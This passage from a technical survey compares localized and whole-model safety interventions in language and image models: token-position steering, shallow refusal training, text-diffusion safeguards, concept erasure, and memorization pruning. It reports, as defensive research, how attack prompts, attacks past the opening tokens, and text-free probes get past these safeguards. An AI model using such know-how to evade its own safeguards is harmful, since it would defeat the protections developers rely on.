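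Another method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment, intervenes where the model is most uncertain about the next token, because a small change there might most easily alter the text that follows. The full method also uses a trained scoring model and several attempts at each output. Eshraghi and colleagues tested only the uncertainty rule, as a gate with a fixed budget, and it fell furthest behind when the budget was small. Uncertainty doesn't reliably mark harmful tokens, since a model can be uncertain between two harmless words or confident about an insult. The test doesn't show how well the full method works, and it slightly handicapped the uncertainty gates, which had to use the uncertainty from the previous step.

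A trigger can fail completely if it misses the harmful content, as with the image detectors in earlier sections. Random steering at least affects every reasonably long output.

### Prompt tokens tolerate less than output tokens

A method can also steer the tokens of the user's prompt, which the model processes before it writes anything. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four choices of which tokens to steer, using two chat models and 100 general concepts, such as a programming language's syntax. For each choice, they found the lowest steering strength at which most outputs began to turn into nonsense.

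| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

A steering strength that suits the last prompt token would be 10 to 16 times too high for the whole prompt. One token should tolerate stronger steering than many, so it is surprising that the output tokens, up to 32 of them, tolerate as much as the last prompt token. This may be because every output token draws on the whole prompt, so damage to the prompt affects the text from its first word.

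These limits measure the strength at which the text breaks down, not how well steering works below it. A position that tolerates a strength of 50 may also need much stronger steering to have any effect. The concepts were unrelated to safety, and the limits are round numbers meant to set the range for other experiments. Even so, they suggest that comparing positions at a single strength can be misleading.

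The right steering strength also varies from prompt to prompt. Gao and colleagues recorded how strongly they had to steer each prompt before the concept appeared. They then checked whether prompts that needed a similar change in their activations also needed a similar strength, and found no meaningful correlation (−0.034 on Gemma). Even with well-chosen tokens, a fixed strength may therefore not work on every prompt.

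### Why refusal depends on the first tokens

For refusals, token position matters more than the results on toxicity suggest. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) recounts a finding by Qi and colleagues that standard safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response. The predictions of a safety-trained model and its base model differ strongly at the start of a response and are nearly the same after that. Qi and colleagues argue in their own paper that safety training should reach "more than just a few tokens deep".

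*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why this happens even though developers train on complete refusals. The base model has learned to continue text consistently, so once a response has begun with an apology and a refusal, the model already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability. Training on the later tokens therefore changes the model little. With the usual training loss, the push towards the correct token is proportional to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 0.05 and a word in its second sentence has 0.99, the pushes are proportional to 0.95 and 0.01.

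The model therefore learns to open with a refusal, but learns much less about abandoning a harmful answer it has already begun. Because it tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, it will usually complete a refusal, but it can also continue a harmful response, wherever in the text the harm began. A few early tokens largely determine which kind of response follows, much like the critical windows in image generation.

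A steering method that aims only to make a model refuse could therefore steer just the first few tokens. But it would have the same weakness as the training, because steering would already have stopped if the response turned harmful later. In principle, a gate such as CFP or CLABS could resume steering at that point, if its direction captured harmful assistance as well as it captures toxic language.

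### Extending safety to later tokens

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a defence that works at any point in a response without retraining. Chat models are trained with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and their tendency to refuse is closely tied to that marker. The defence inserts the marker again partway through a response, which restores that tendency and can stop a harmful answer.

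Activations at the inserted marker also separate harmful from harmless responses well, and more so as the response grows. At the last ordinary token, the two kinds of response remain hard to tell apart. A detector that monitors only ordinary tokens could therefore miss information that is readily available at an inserted marker. This could affect CFP and CLABS, which both rely on the current token's activation.

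*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* changes the training instead, so it is a whole-model edit. To measure how deep the effect reaches, it takes an unsafe response and calculates at each token

$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{P_{\text{before}}(t)}{P_{\text{after}}(t)}$$

$P_{\text{before}}(t)$ and $P_{\text{after}}(t)$ are the model's probabilities for the unsafe token at position $t$ before and after safety training, given the prompt and the response so far. A positive value means that safety training made the unsafe token less likely. For tokens 20 to 100, the average rose from 3.3 with the baseline training to 9.0 with the new method. With natural logarithms, this means a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,100 times less likely with the new method. Even the baseline had a considerable effect beyond the opening, so "a few tokens deep" describes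 where the effect is strongest rather than a sharp limit. According to the paper, the deeper effect improves resistance to attacks that get past the opening tokens.

A third approach keeps the decision at a definite place in the text but moves it after an explicit assessment. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first writes an assessment of the conversation, then states a decision, and then replies. Training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment and most strongly around the decision token. After that token, the predictions of the trained and untrained models gradually converge. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly.

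### Text diffusion models

Text diffusion models start with a fully masked response instead of writing from left to right. At each denoising step, they predict all the missing tokens at once and reveal some of them. As in image generation, a safeguard can therefore target positions and steps independently, and it can act on the whole response before most of the tokens are revealed.

The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD), which Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) introduced in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, does this without retraining. It needs a set of unsafe example texts, usually 500 to 1,000. The idea comes from an exact relation that Yusuf, Park and other researchers had earlier used for images. Let $D$ be the model's prediction for the finished text, averaged over everything it might be. $D$ mixes a safe prediction and an unsafe one, with weights $1-\pi$ and $\pi$, where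 $\pi$ is the probability that the text is turning into something unsafe. Solving for the safe prediction gives

$$D_{\text{safe}} = D + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\big(D - D_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

The correction multiplies the difference between the two predictions by the same ratio that sets the strength of Dynamic Negative Guidance in image models. If $\pi$ is 0.2, this ratio is one quarter.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a real model, so SAD estimates them from the example texts. It gives more weight to examples that agree with the tokens revealed so far, and combines them into a distribution $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ over the tokens at each position. It then adjusts the model's own distribution $p_\theta$ at every masked position:

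$$p_{\text{SAD}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p_\theta + w\,(\log p_\theta - \log p_{\text{unsafe}})\big)$$

Here $w$ depends on a strength that the operator sets and on how well the examples match. Suppose the model assigns two words equal probability at some position, but one of them is 60 times more common there in the weighted examples. With $w = 0.5$, the more common word becomes about 7.7 times ($\sqrt{60}$) less likely than the other.

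At the first step, every position is masked, so all the examples match equally well and SAD pushes away from their average, whatever the user asked. SAD also treats each position separately, so it can't represent a harmful phrase made of individually harmless words, and it may miss a harmful phrase that appears a few positions earlier or later than in the examples.

### The active window

SAD corrects the predictions only during a window at the start of generation. Correcting roughly the first quarter of the steps worked best. Later windows had little effect on safety, and longer ones reduced quality without making the text safer. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, likewise found that steering influenced refusals most in the early denoising steps. A short window also slows generation less. On LLaDA, a text diffusion model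 with eight billion parameters, correcting 64 of 256 steps slowed generation by 18%, compared with 37% for 192 steps.

The improvement in safety was modest. On toxic prompts, the share of unsafe outputs fell from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA and from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM, a smaller model. Results against attacks depended heavily on the kind of attack. For an updated version of LLaDA, the success rate of one family of attacks fell from 43.6% to 29.0%, while that of another fell only from 64.3% to 62.8%. Yusuf and colleagues report the best setting they found for each defence, so an operator who had to choose settings in advance might do worse.

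As a side effect, SAD also reduced the instruction-tuned LLaDA's refusals of plain harmful requests in one test set from 87.4% to 6.6%. The share of responses that the main classifier judged harmful hardly changed, falling from 4.6% to 4.2%, so most of the refusals seem to have been replaced by harmless answers on the same topic. SAD did worse on a second classifier in some tests. In one, the classifier flagged 11.8% of responses to plain harmful requests when SAD was combined with another defence, compared with 4.6% for the other defence alone. Yusuf and colleagues suspect that this classifier reacts to the more engaged style of the answers, but without human ratings they cannot rule out that SAD made some responses more harmful.

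## What do localized interventions gain and lose against whole-model edits?

A simpler alternative to localized methods is to edit the model's weights once and leave every later run alone. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches when they tested Detect-and-Guide, which confines guidance to the region where an optimized attention map detects nudity. They ran every method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same prompts and detector, so the numbers in the table are comparable.

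Detections are body parts that NudeNet marked as exposed. VQA Score measures how well images match harmless prompts, and FID measures how much those images differ from the unedited model's. The last two columns count detections in images generated from two published sets of attack prompts.

| Method | Kind | Detections, I2P sexual prompts | VQA Score | FID | Detections, Ring-A-Bell | Detections, MMA |
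|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 1,070 | 0.70 | 0 | 3,279 | 2,732 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | Localized | 207 | 0.64 | 41.1 | 1,864 | 1,409 |
| SEGA | Localized | 155 | 0.70 | 33.5 | 1,097 | 945 |
| Detect-and-Guide | Localized | 86 | 0.72 | 23.7 | 389 | 612 |
| ESD-u | Whole-model | 63 | 0.63 | 50.6 | 402 | 60 |
| MACE | Whole-model | 56 | 0.59 | 51.0 | 14 | 16 |
| AdvUnlearn | Whole-model | 10 | 0.54 | 44.6 | 0 | 14 |
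| SalUn | Whole-model | 0 | 0.42 | 87.7 | 0 | 2 |

On I2P, MACE and Detect-and-Guide both removed over 90% of the detections. Much of the gap between them comes from male chests, which account for 32 of Detect-and-Guide's 86 remaining detections and 10 of MACE's 56. Without these, Detect-and-Guide has 54 and MACE has 46.

The two methods differ much more on harmless prompts, where MACE lowered the VQA Score from 0.70 to 0.59 and Detect-and-Guide did not lower it. MACE's images showed less of what the prompt asked for, but they did not look worse in general. Their FID, measured against real photographs, was slightly better than the unedited model's (56.0 against 58.0).

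Among the four whole-model edits, the VQA Score falls as the nudity count falls. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for DUO and STEREO, two edits designed to resist attacks. They were generally more robust than edits not designed for this, but damaged other content significantly more. The localized methods show no such trade-off, because Detect-and-Guide beats Safe Latent Diffusion and SEGA in every column. Acting during generation is therefore not enough to preserve alignment, and the outline of the unsafe region probably matters a lot.

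### Attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The whole-model edits did much better against attacks. On MMA, Detect-and-Guide removed 77.6% of detections and MACE removed 99.4%. (The paper swaps the total and the buttocks count in Detect-and-Guide's row, listing them as 127 and 612. The five body-part counts add up to 612 only when the two are exchanged, and a total of 612 also matches the stated 77.6%.) The gap remains when male chests are left out, with 429 detections for Detect-and-Guide and 15 for MACE.

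Li and colleagues conclude that Detect-and-Guide is as robust as fine-tuned models. It is as robust as ESD-u on Ring-A-Bell, but less robust than MACE, AdvUnlearn and SalUn on both sets. A likely reason is that guidance leaves the model able to draw nudity and has to outweigh the prompt during generation. Guidance that is too weak may achieve nothing. On Ring-A-Bell, the Weak and Medium settings of Safe Latent Diffusion gave slightly more detections than no safeguard.

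The test covers one concept on a model from 2022, with each whole-model edit at a single strength. A weaker version of MACE might have matched Detect-and-Guide on both nudity and alignment. The fidelity result also depends on which methods are compared. When Kil and colleagues tested Example-Based Spatial Guidance on the same model, harmless images differed slightly more from the original than with ESD (FID 6.3 against 4.9). They differed more still with two other whole-model edits, UCE (11.5) and RECE (10.3). Both recalculate cross-attention weights with a direct formula, and RECE repeats the calculation to catch what the first edit missed.

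### The comparison on newer models

In a 2026 comparison on FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer, Yang and colleagues tested their method UVR, which finds unsafe image patches and restricts the information that reaches them. The table shows the number of unsafe images. In the editing columns, the model received an unsafe reference picture and an instruction.

| Method | Kind | I2P prompts | Attack prompts | Edits of I2P pictures | Edits of attack pictures |
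|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 207 | 449 | 175 | 402 |
| UVR | Localized | 40 | 97 | 46 | 151 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | Localized | 46 | 220 | 69 | 319 |
| ESD | Whole-model | 48 | 193 | 94 | 397 |
| UCE | Whole-model | 53 | 239 | 102 | 397 |
| EraseAnything | Whole-model | 86 | 265 | 97 | 400 |

Here the localized method is more robust, leaving half as many unsafe images as ESD on the attack prompts. Its advantage over ESD on harmless prompts has almost disappeared. The VQA Score, out of 100 in this test, was 87.5 without a safeguard, 87.4 with UVR and 86.2 with ESD.

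The reversal may be due more to the whole-model edits in the comparison than to UVR. MACE, AdvUnlearn and SalUn, the most robust methods in the older test, are missing from this one. Some older erasure methods do not run on newer models. *GEM* (2026), another study of erasure on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, left out STEREO and Receler because the methods or their code did not work on those models. *GEM* also notes that the best settings for ESD are less well established there.

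Kil and colleagues found a similar advantage for their localized method on Stable Diffusion 3. Averaged over the seven I2P categories, 65% of images were safe or partly safe with their method, compared with 51% with RECE, 49% with UCE and 41% without a safeguard. Their main tests also omit MACE and AdvUnlearn. Not all localized methods carry over well to newer models. On FLUX.1-dev, GuardPaint stopped only 15% of the attacks from one family that would otherwise have succeeded.

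### Attributes that move to another object

A weight edit can also change how the model draws the rest of a prompt. To measure this, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built a benchmark that combines 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials. Each attribute can also be left out, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They tested six whole-model edits: UCE, RECE, MACE, ESD, AdvUnlearn and SPM, which adds small trained modules.

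To test for attribute leakage, they erased one object and then prompted for it, with an attribute, alongside a second object. With "bench" erased, a prompt might be "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". They then used four recognition models to check the image for a wooden bench, which should be gone, and for a wooden bird, which was not in the prompt.

According to CLIP, one of these recognition models, the unedited generator drew the first object with its attribute in 92% of images and gave the attribute to the second object in 35%. After erasure with RECE, these figures were 24% and 57%. This leakage rose to between 52% and 61% for all six edits, and the other three models gave similar results. The attention maps suggest that leakage rises because the word "wooden" is still in the prompt when the bench disappears, and its attention shifts to the bird.

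Saha and colleagues' comparison of methods does not show a simple trade-off between erasure and leakage, although they describe leakage as a side effect of effective erasure. RECE erased the most and leaked less than every edit except UCE, while SPM and ESD erased the least and leaked the most. Some leakage might also occur with any method of removing the bench, because "wooden" would no longer have a noun to describe. The benchmark includes no localized method, but one that replaces the bench after the layout has formed might leak less, since "wooden" would already be tied to that part of the image.

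### Damage to neighbour concepts

The same benchmark shows that erasure weakens concepts the model should keep. For each erased object, Saha and colleagues tested the remaining prompts and measured how close each was to the target by CLIP text similarity and by the number of differing attributes. The share of images showing the requested object fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, depending on the edit. The drop was largest for prompts close to the target. For example, after "blue couch" was erased, the edited models could no longer draw a blue chair.

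Localized methods such as GLoCE can also weaken neighbour concepts. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* offers a reply with its method NLCE, which needs no training and works in three stages. (*Localized-Attention-Guided Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes the same three stages under the name LACE.)

Before generation, NLCE collects about ten neighbours of the target from a large list such as Wikipedia titles. It keeps concrete, well-known concepts and ranks them by how much their images resemble the target's. For the Bluetick, a hunting dog, the neighbours include the Beagle and the Basset Hound, but also the cartoon character Huckleberry Hound.

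The first stage multiplies the key and value matrices of cross-attention by

$$P = (I - \beta P_F) + \gamma P_N P_F$$

where $P_F$ keeps the part of a vector that lies along the target's directions, $P_N$ does the same for the neighbours, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strengths. The first term removes the target's part. The second puts back whatever portion of it the neighbours share.

Suppose the Bluetick points along (1, 0), the Beagle points along (0.8, 0.6), and both strengths are 1. Removing the Bluetick's direction turns the Beagle into (0, 0.6), which has a component of only 0.36 along the Beagle's original direction. The second term adds (0.512, 0.384), which brings that component back to 1. The Bluetick becomes (0.64, 0.48), a weaker vector in the Beagle's original direction. The published images show the same effect. Requests for an erased flower, Alpine Sea Holly, produced similar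 flowers such as clematis.

This first stage applies to the whole image at every step, so it is not localized. The researchers considered editing only the target's tokens, but found that the concept could return through other tokens.

The second stage runs the denoiser twice at each step. The first pass adds up the attention maps of any tokens that still point strongly along the target's directions, which shows where traces of the target remain. The second pass weakens attention to those tokens at those positions. In the third stage, NLCE turns the same map into a mask and sets the denoiser's features inside it to zero. On dog breeds, the third stage rarely had anything left to remove.

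The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased flower or breed, and how often it recognized the others when the prompt named them.

| Method | Camellia: erased | Camellia: others | Bluetick: erased | Bluetick: others | Ten breeds: erased | Ten breeds: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 4% | 54% | 0% | 46% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| RECE | 0% | 70% | 0% | 73% | 2% | 20% |
| GLoCE | 92% | 79% | 28% | 74% | 78% | 78% |
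| NLCE | 12% | 84% | 0% | 76% | 27% | 92% |

NLCE preserved the most neighbours in every test, although its lead over RECE on the Bluetick was small. Each single target has only 25 images, so one image changes its result by four percentage points. GLoCE mostly failed to erase the camellia. Its gate opens only where features exceed those of similar permitted concepts, and flowers may be too alike for the camellia's features to pass that threshold.

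NLCE preserved more breeds after erasing ten than after erasing one, which looks odd. With several targets, NLCE first checks which of them the prompt mentions or closely resembles, and applies only the matching edits. Many prompts for other breeds may therefore have run with no edit. Changing the strength of the neighbour term did not change the 92% figure, which also suggests that the prompt check accounts for much of it.

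NLCE depends on finding the right neighbours. For the breed "Chow", it retrieved names such as Chi-Chi's and Shou Zi Chew, and the erasure failed. Searching for "Chow (Dog Breed)" returned the Pomeranian and other dogs. NLCE is also less robust than RECE, the strongest whole-model edit in its tests, with an attack success rate of 29.6% on Ring-A-Bell compared with 13.4% for RECE.

### Routes that bypass the prompt

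In the FLUX.1 editing test, ESD and UCE reduced the number of unsafe edits of attack pictures only from 402 to 397. Both methods change how the model responds to text, not to reference pictures. In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue from failures of this kind that most whole-model edits redirect the link between a word and an image but leave the model able to produce the image by another route.

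They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six attacks that use text or its encoded form, and with a probe that uses no text. The table shows the share of cases with recognizable nudity.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Most successful text attack | Text-free probe | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 35.6% | 70.5% | 42.4% | 14.0 |
| MACE | 0% | 17.6% | 43.2% | 12.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 49.3% | 44.9% | 15.4 |
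| SalUn | 0% | 0% | 47.5% | 31.1 |
| STEREO | 0% | 1.1% | 47.5% | 15.7 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 15.5 |

By this measure, the earlier edits stopped ordinary requests but gave no protection against the text-free probe.

VisualErase is itself a whole-model edit, but its training examples are localized. For nudity, Xiang and colleagues took 109 images and used inpainting to add clothes, copying every pixel outside the mask from the original. They then add noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of the original, $z_{\text{src}}$, and train the model to denoise it into the clothed version, $z_{\text{ref}}$. The noise prediction that would lead there is

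$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - \alpha_t z_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z_{\text{src}} - z_{\text{ref}})$$

where $z_t = \alpha_t z_{\text{src}} + \sigma_t\epsilon$ is the noisy latent. If a cell away from the figure is the same in both versions, the last term vanishes and the target is the ordinary noise. If a cell on the body is 1.0 in the original and 0.2 in the clothed version, with $\alpha_t = 0.8$ and $\sigma_t = 0.6$, the target rises by about 1.07. The training signal is therefore concentrated on the body, even though the resulting weight change affects every image.

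Xiang and colleagues apply this target with both the original prompt and an empty one. A third loss term keeps the model's predictions for the clothed images close to the original model's. In a test on Van Gogh's style, the text-free probe could still recover 66% of cases after training with the original prompt alone, 2% after training with the empty prompt alone, and none after training with both. Adding the third term improved FID from 22.0 to 14.7.

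These results support the argument, but the same group developed the text-free probe, and the main tests cover only three concepts on one old model. A user would probably need direct access to the model to run such a probe, so it matters most for models whose weights are released.

The argument also applies to localized methods that depend on text, such as corrections to the encoded prompt. UVR's search of the output patches reduces the problem but does not solve it, since 151 edits of the attack pictures were still unsafe.

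### Who can switch the safeguard off

With open models, the main advantage of a weight edit is that users cannot simply delete it from the code. But it protects little if the unedited weights are already public, as they are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model used in most of these experiments. For lasting protection, a developer would have to edit the model before its first release, and the edit would have to withstand users with full access. The text-free results suggest that most existing edits would not.

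Localized methods are easy to change, which is an advantage on a hosted service. With Example-Based Spatial Guidance, an operator can ban another concept by writing keywords and safe counterparts, preferably with some example images. Detect-and-Guide needs about three labelled images for each additional concept, and UVR works with two.

Adding concepts this way can also leave effectiveness almost unchanged. Kil and colleagues' method averaged 73.6% safe or partly safe images when it handled the seven I2P categories one at a time and 73.1% when it handled them together. RECE's average fell from 37.6% to 29.1%.

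Localized methods have the drawback of adding computation to every image. In NLCE's timings for erasing ten concepts, ESD took 540 seconds to prepare and 2.2 seconds per image. Safe Latent Diffusion needed no preparation but took 5.4 seconds per image, so ESD takes less total time from the 169th image onward. NLCE took 480 seconds to prepare and 5.0 seconds per image, so ESD takes less total time than NLCE from the 22nd image. On FLUX.1-dev, ESD added no time to a 19-second run, while Safe Latent Diffusion added 12 seconds. A service that makes millions of images would need the extra computation for each one, unless a quick check let harmless requests skip the safeguard.

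A hosted service can also filter requests and finished images. Users cannot disable these filters, but the filters can block legitimate work. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues asked a GPT-based image service to make Taylor Swift unrecognizable in an image. The output filter blocked the first attempt, and the input filter rejected a reworded request because it involved a public figure.

### What the common measures miss

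All these comparisons depend on automatic detectors, which can disagree sharply about the same images. After Xiang and colleagues erased nudity with VisualErase, NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases from one attack, but their stricter test, which combines NudeNet with a vision-language model, found recognizable nudity in none. NudeNet's false alarms included blurred patches, male torsos, armour and puppets. For the unedited model on ordinary prompts, the nudity rate was 94.1% with NudeNet and 35.6% with the stricter test.

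On 83 images with human labels, the stricter test raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity, so a result of 0% does not prove that nothing got through. The researchers also chose its thresholds on those same images. The choice of test can change the ranking of methods. In the attack with 36 flagged cases, VisualErase, SalUn and STEREO all score 0% on the stricter test, but with NudeNet VisualErase scores 30.5%, worse than SalUn's 13.4% and STEREO's 25.4%.

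Measures of artistic style vary even more. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on paintings recognized Van Gogh's style in 4% of images after erasure with MACE. In the NLCE tests, GPT-5 recognized it in 80%. The prompts differed too, but the two results support opposite conclusions about whether MACE can erase a style.

Ruined images can also pass as safe. On Ring-A-Bell, Kil and colleagues found that RECE produced no fully unsafe images, but 45.6% of its images no longer had a recognizable subject. Their own method left 2.5% fully unsafe and lost the subject in 1.3%. VisualErase sometimes covers a body with a blur instead of clothes, and the stricter nudity test also counts that as a success.

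A detector can count only the harms it has classes for. The NudeNet counts in the Detect-and-Guide tests cover five kinds of exposed body part, so a sexual act under a sheet would count as safe, as would a severed limb or a racist caricature. Female chests also made up 838 of the unedited model's 1,070 detections, so a safeguard that removed only those would cut the count by 78%. Yang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to the models, which show female nudity far more often than male nudity, and warn that safeguards should be checked for whether they preserve or amplify that bias.

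## Does harm sit where localized methods assume it does?

The detectors that score safeguards mostly count things with an outline, such as exposed body parts. Localized methods rely on a stronger version of the same idea, which is that harm has a place where a developer can find it and change it. This idea combines four premises:

1. The harm occupies a limited part of the output.
2. A limited part of the model's computation produces it.
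3. A detector can find that part while there is still time to act.
4. The rest of the model will not restore what the intervention removes.

Experiments on localized methods usually test exposed body parts, which are close to the most favourable case for the methods' assumptions about where harm sits. These assumptions look weaker for an artist's style, a hateful pairing of harmless objects, a stereotype visible only across many images, or dangerous instructions spread over innocuous sentences. Experiments rarely cover the last three, so judging the assumptions there takes some guesswork.

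### Harms without a region

An artist's style isn't confined to one region of an image that a safeguard could mask. A safeguard can still act on style at particular denoising steps, but this is difficult because the model seems to determine the style before a detector can recognize it.

A mask can miss a hateful pairing of objects even when both have clear outlines. Suppose a picture shows a swarm of rats pouring out of a place of worship. A method that scores image patches one at a time would probably pass both the rats and the building, because each is harmless alone. Attention mixes information between patches, so the rat patches may carry some trace of the building, but perhaps not enough to use. A vision-language model that evaluates the whole picture could detect the insult once both objects are visible, but an edit would still have to be chosen. Removing the rats would work, and so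 would replacing the building with a barn, so changing either object is a good way to intervene even though the harm lies in their combination.

A stereotype may not be present in any single output. If a model draws a man in 90% of its pictures of doctors, nothing is wrong with any one of those pictures. One picture is also weak evidence of the skew, because this model is only 1.8 times as likely as an evenly balanced one to draw a man (0.9 ÷ 0.5). Ten men in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the skewed model produces this 35% of the time and the balanced one 0.1% of the time. A safeguard that examines each run separately cannot use that evidence, however good its detector is.

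Such a safeguard could still reduce the skew if the developer had measured it beforehand. To reach an even balance, it would have to turn four in nine of the male doctors into women, chosen at random, so its gate would open for reasons unrelated to the picture being generated. Safe Latent Diffusion was applied to an easier case, nudity and nationality, where each nude image could be detected on its own, but it still did not close the gap between countries. GuardPaint would not intervene, because its auditor has no class for stereotypes.

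Dangerous instructions can resemble the hateful pairing in that each sentence may describe an ordinary step and only the sequence is dangerous. A gate that compares the current token with a direction for toxic language then has nothing to detect. Checking the whole response looks more promising, since the markers that any-depth alignment inserts gave a clearer signal as the response grew. But by the time the evidence is strong, the model has already written much of the answer. A hosted service can hold the text back until the check is complete, unless it shows each token immediately.

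### Tracing a fact to one layer and editing it at another

The premise about computation is harder to test because it concerns the model's internals. Researchers have studied it most closely with simple facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) posed the first major challenge in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, where they asked whether finding where a language model stores a fact helps to change it.

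They located facts with causal tracing, the same damage-and-restore test that singled out the first block of CLIP's text encoder. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then copy the original activations of a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

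$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring some layers brought the probability back to 0.50, their tracing effect would be 0.499 ÷ 0.922, or 0.54. A high value suggests that those layers carry the fact.

ROME, an editing method, changes one matrix in one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. Its developers chose a fairly early layer because tracing effects were large there on average. Hase and colleagues tested this choice on 652 individual facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, already answered correctly. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME should work best on the facts that trace strongly to the edited layer. At layer 6, the usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice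 of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing may have had little left to explain in the ROME results. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure at that one layer. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, yet tracing still added at most 3.2%. Only a contrived task that used the same noisy prompts as the tracing came close to that maximum.

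An edit can work away from the traced layers because each layer adds to a running vector, and the final answer depends on the total. Suppose layers 16 to 20 add 3 units in favour of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 adds 5 units in favour of "Paris". If these are the only candidates, the model answers "Paris" with probability

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^3} \approx 0.88$$

The edit outweighs what layers 16 to 20 contribute but does not remove it. Real models are more complicated because later layers also respond to the changed vector. Hase and colleagues offer this kind of overriding as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

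So successfully editing a fact at one layer is poor evidence that the model stores it there. The same caution applies to safety edits. The side effects of editing a text encoder's first block depended heavily on which later output the edit targeted, and steering a random half of a text's tokens reduced toxicity almost as much as steering all of them.

The experiments cover short factual prompts and two fairly small models. They measure only whether the answer changed, but a safeguard must also hold up when a user tries to get the old answer back. Some harms may not come from a separate part of the model. The features that draw rats and buildings are also necessary for innocent pictures, and much of the knowledge behind a dangerous procedure may be ordinary chemistry or programming.

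### The dispute over memorized images

Image models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly when prompted with its original caption. These images make a good test of localization because researchers know precisely what the intervention should remove.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, reported that small numbers of neurons were responsible for memorization in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, NeMo, looks in the cross-attention value layers for neurons that respond unusually strongly to a memorized caption. It switches them all off, then switches them back on one at a time and keeps only those that affect memorization. It identified a median of four neurons for images that the model copied exactly, and only one neuron for 28 captions. Switching off the selected neurons cut the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching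 off random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. General image quality hardly changed even with 750 neurons off.

Some of these neurons were not specific to one image. Two of them accounted for 17% of the exactly copied captions, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers. When the model copied only a template, such as a phone case with varying patterns, about a third of the captions involved 50 or more neurons. Hintersdorf and colleagues also caution that the neurons trigger the copying but other parts of the network carry it out.

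Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, looked for memorization in the feed-forward layers instead. They adapted Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the activations it receives. A weight counts as memorizing if its score is in the top 1% of its row for memorized captions and is higher for them than for a blank prompt. Different groups of captions identified largely the same weights, so they concluded that memorized images share a small set of weights, which a developer can set to zero.

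Both groups had found a small set of weights, but in different kinds of layers. In *Finding Dori* (ICML 2026), Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, including all five NeMo researchers, then tested whether the images were gone by checking if any input other than the original captions could make the pruned model reproduce them. The table shows the share of memorized images that the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

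| Model | Pruning | Original captions | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | 0.98 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | None | 1.00 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Wanda | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Pruning had cut the link between the caption and the image but left the image in the model. The test reproduced almost none of the images that the model had not memorized, so it was not simply forcing the model to draw whatever the researchers wanted. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda instead of 1% eliminated the memorized images but badly damaged the model's other output.

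Kowalczuk and colleagues give three lines of evidence that memorization is not local:

- The inputs that reproduce one image lie scattered across the whole space of encoded prompts, even farther apart than random points.
- Different inputs that reproduce the same image cause activations that differ about as much as those for different memorized images.
- Both pruning methods pick different weights for the same image, depending on which input they start from. With Wanda, the overlap between two selections was below 60% in most layers.

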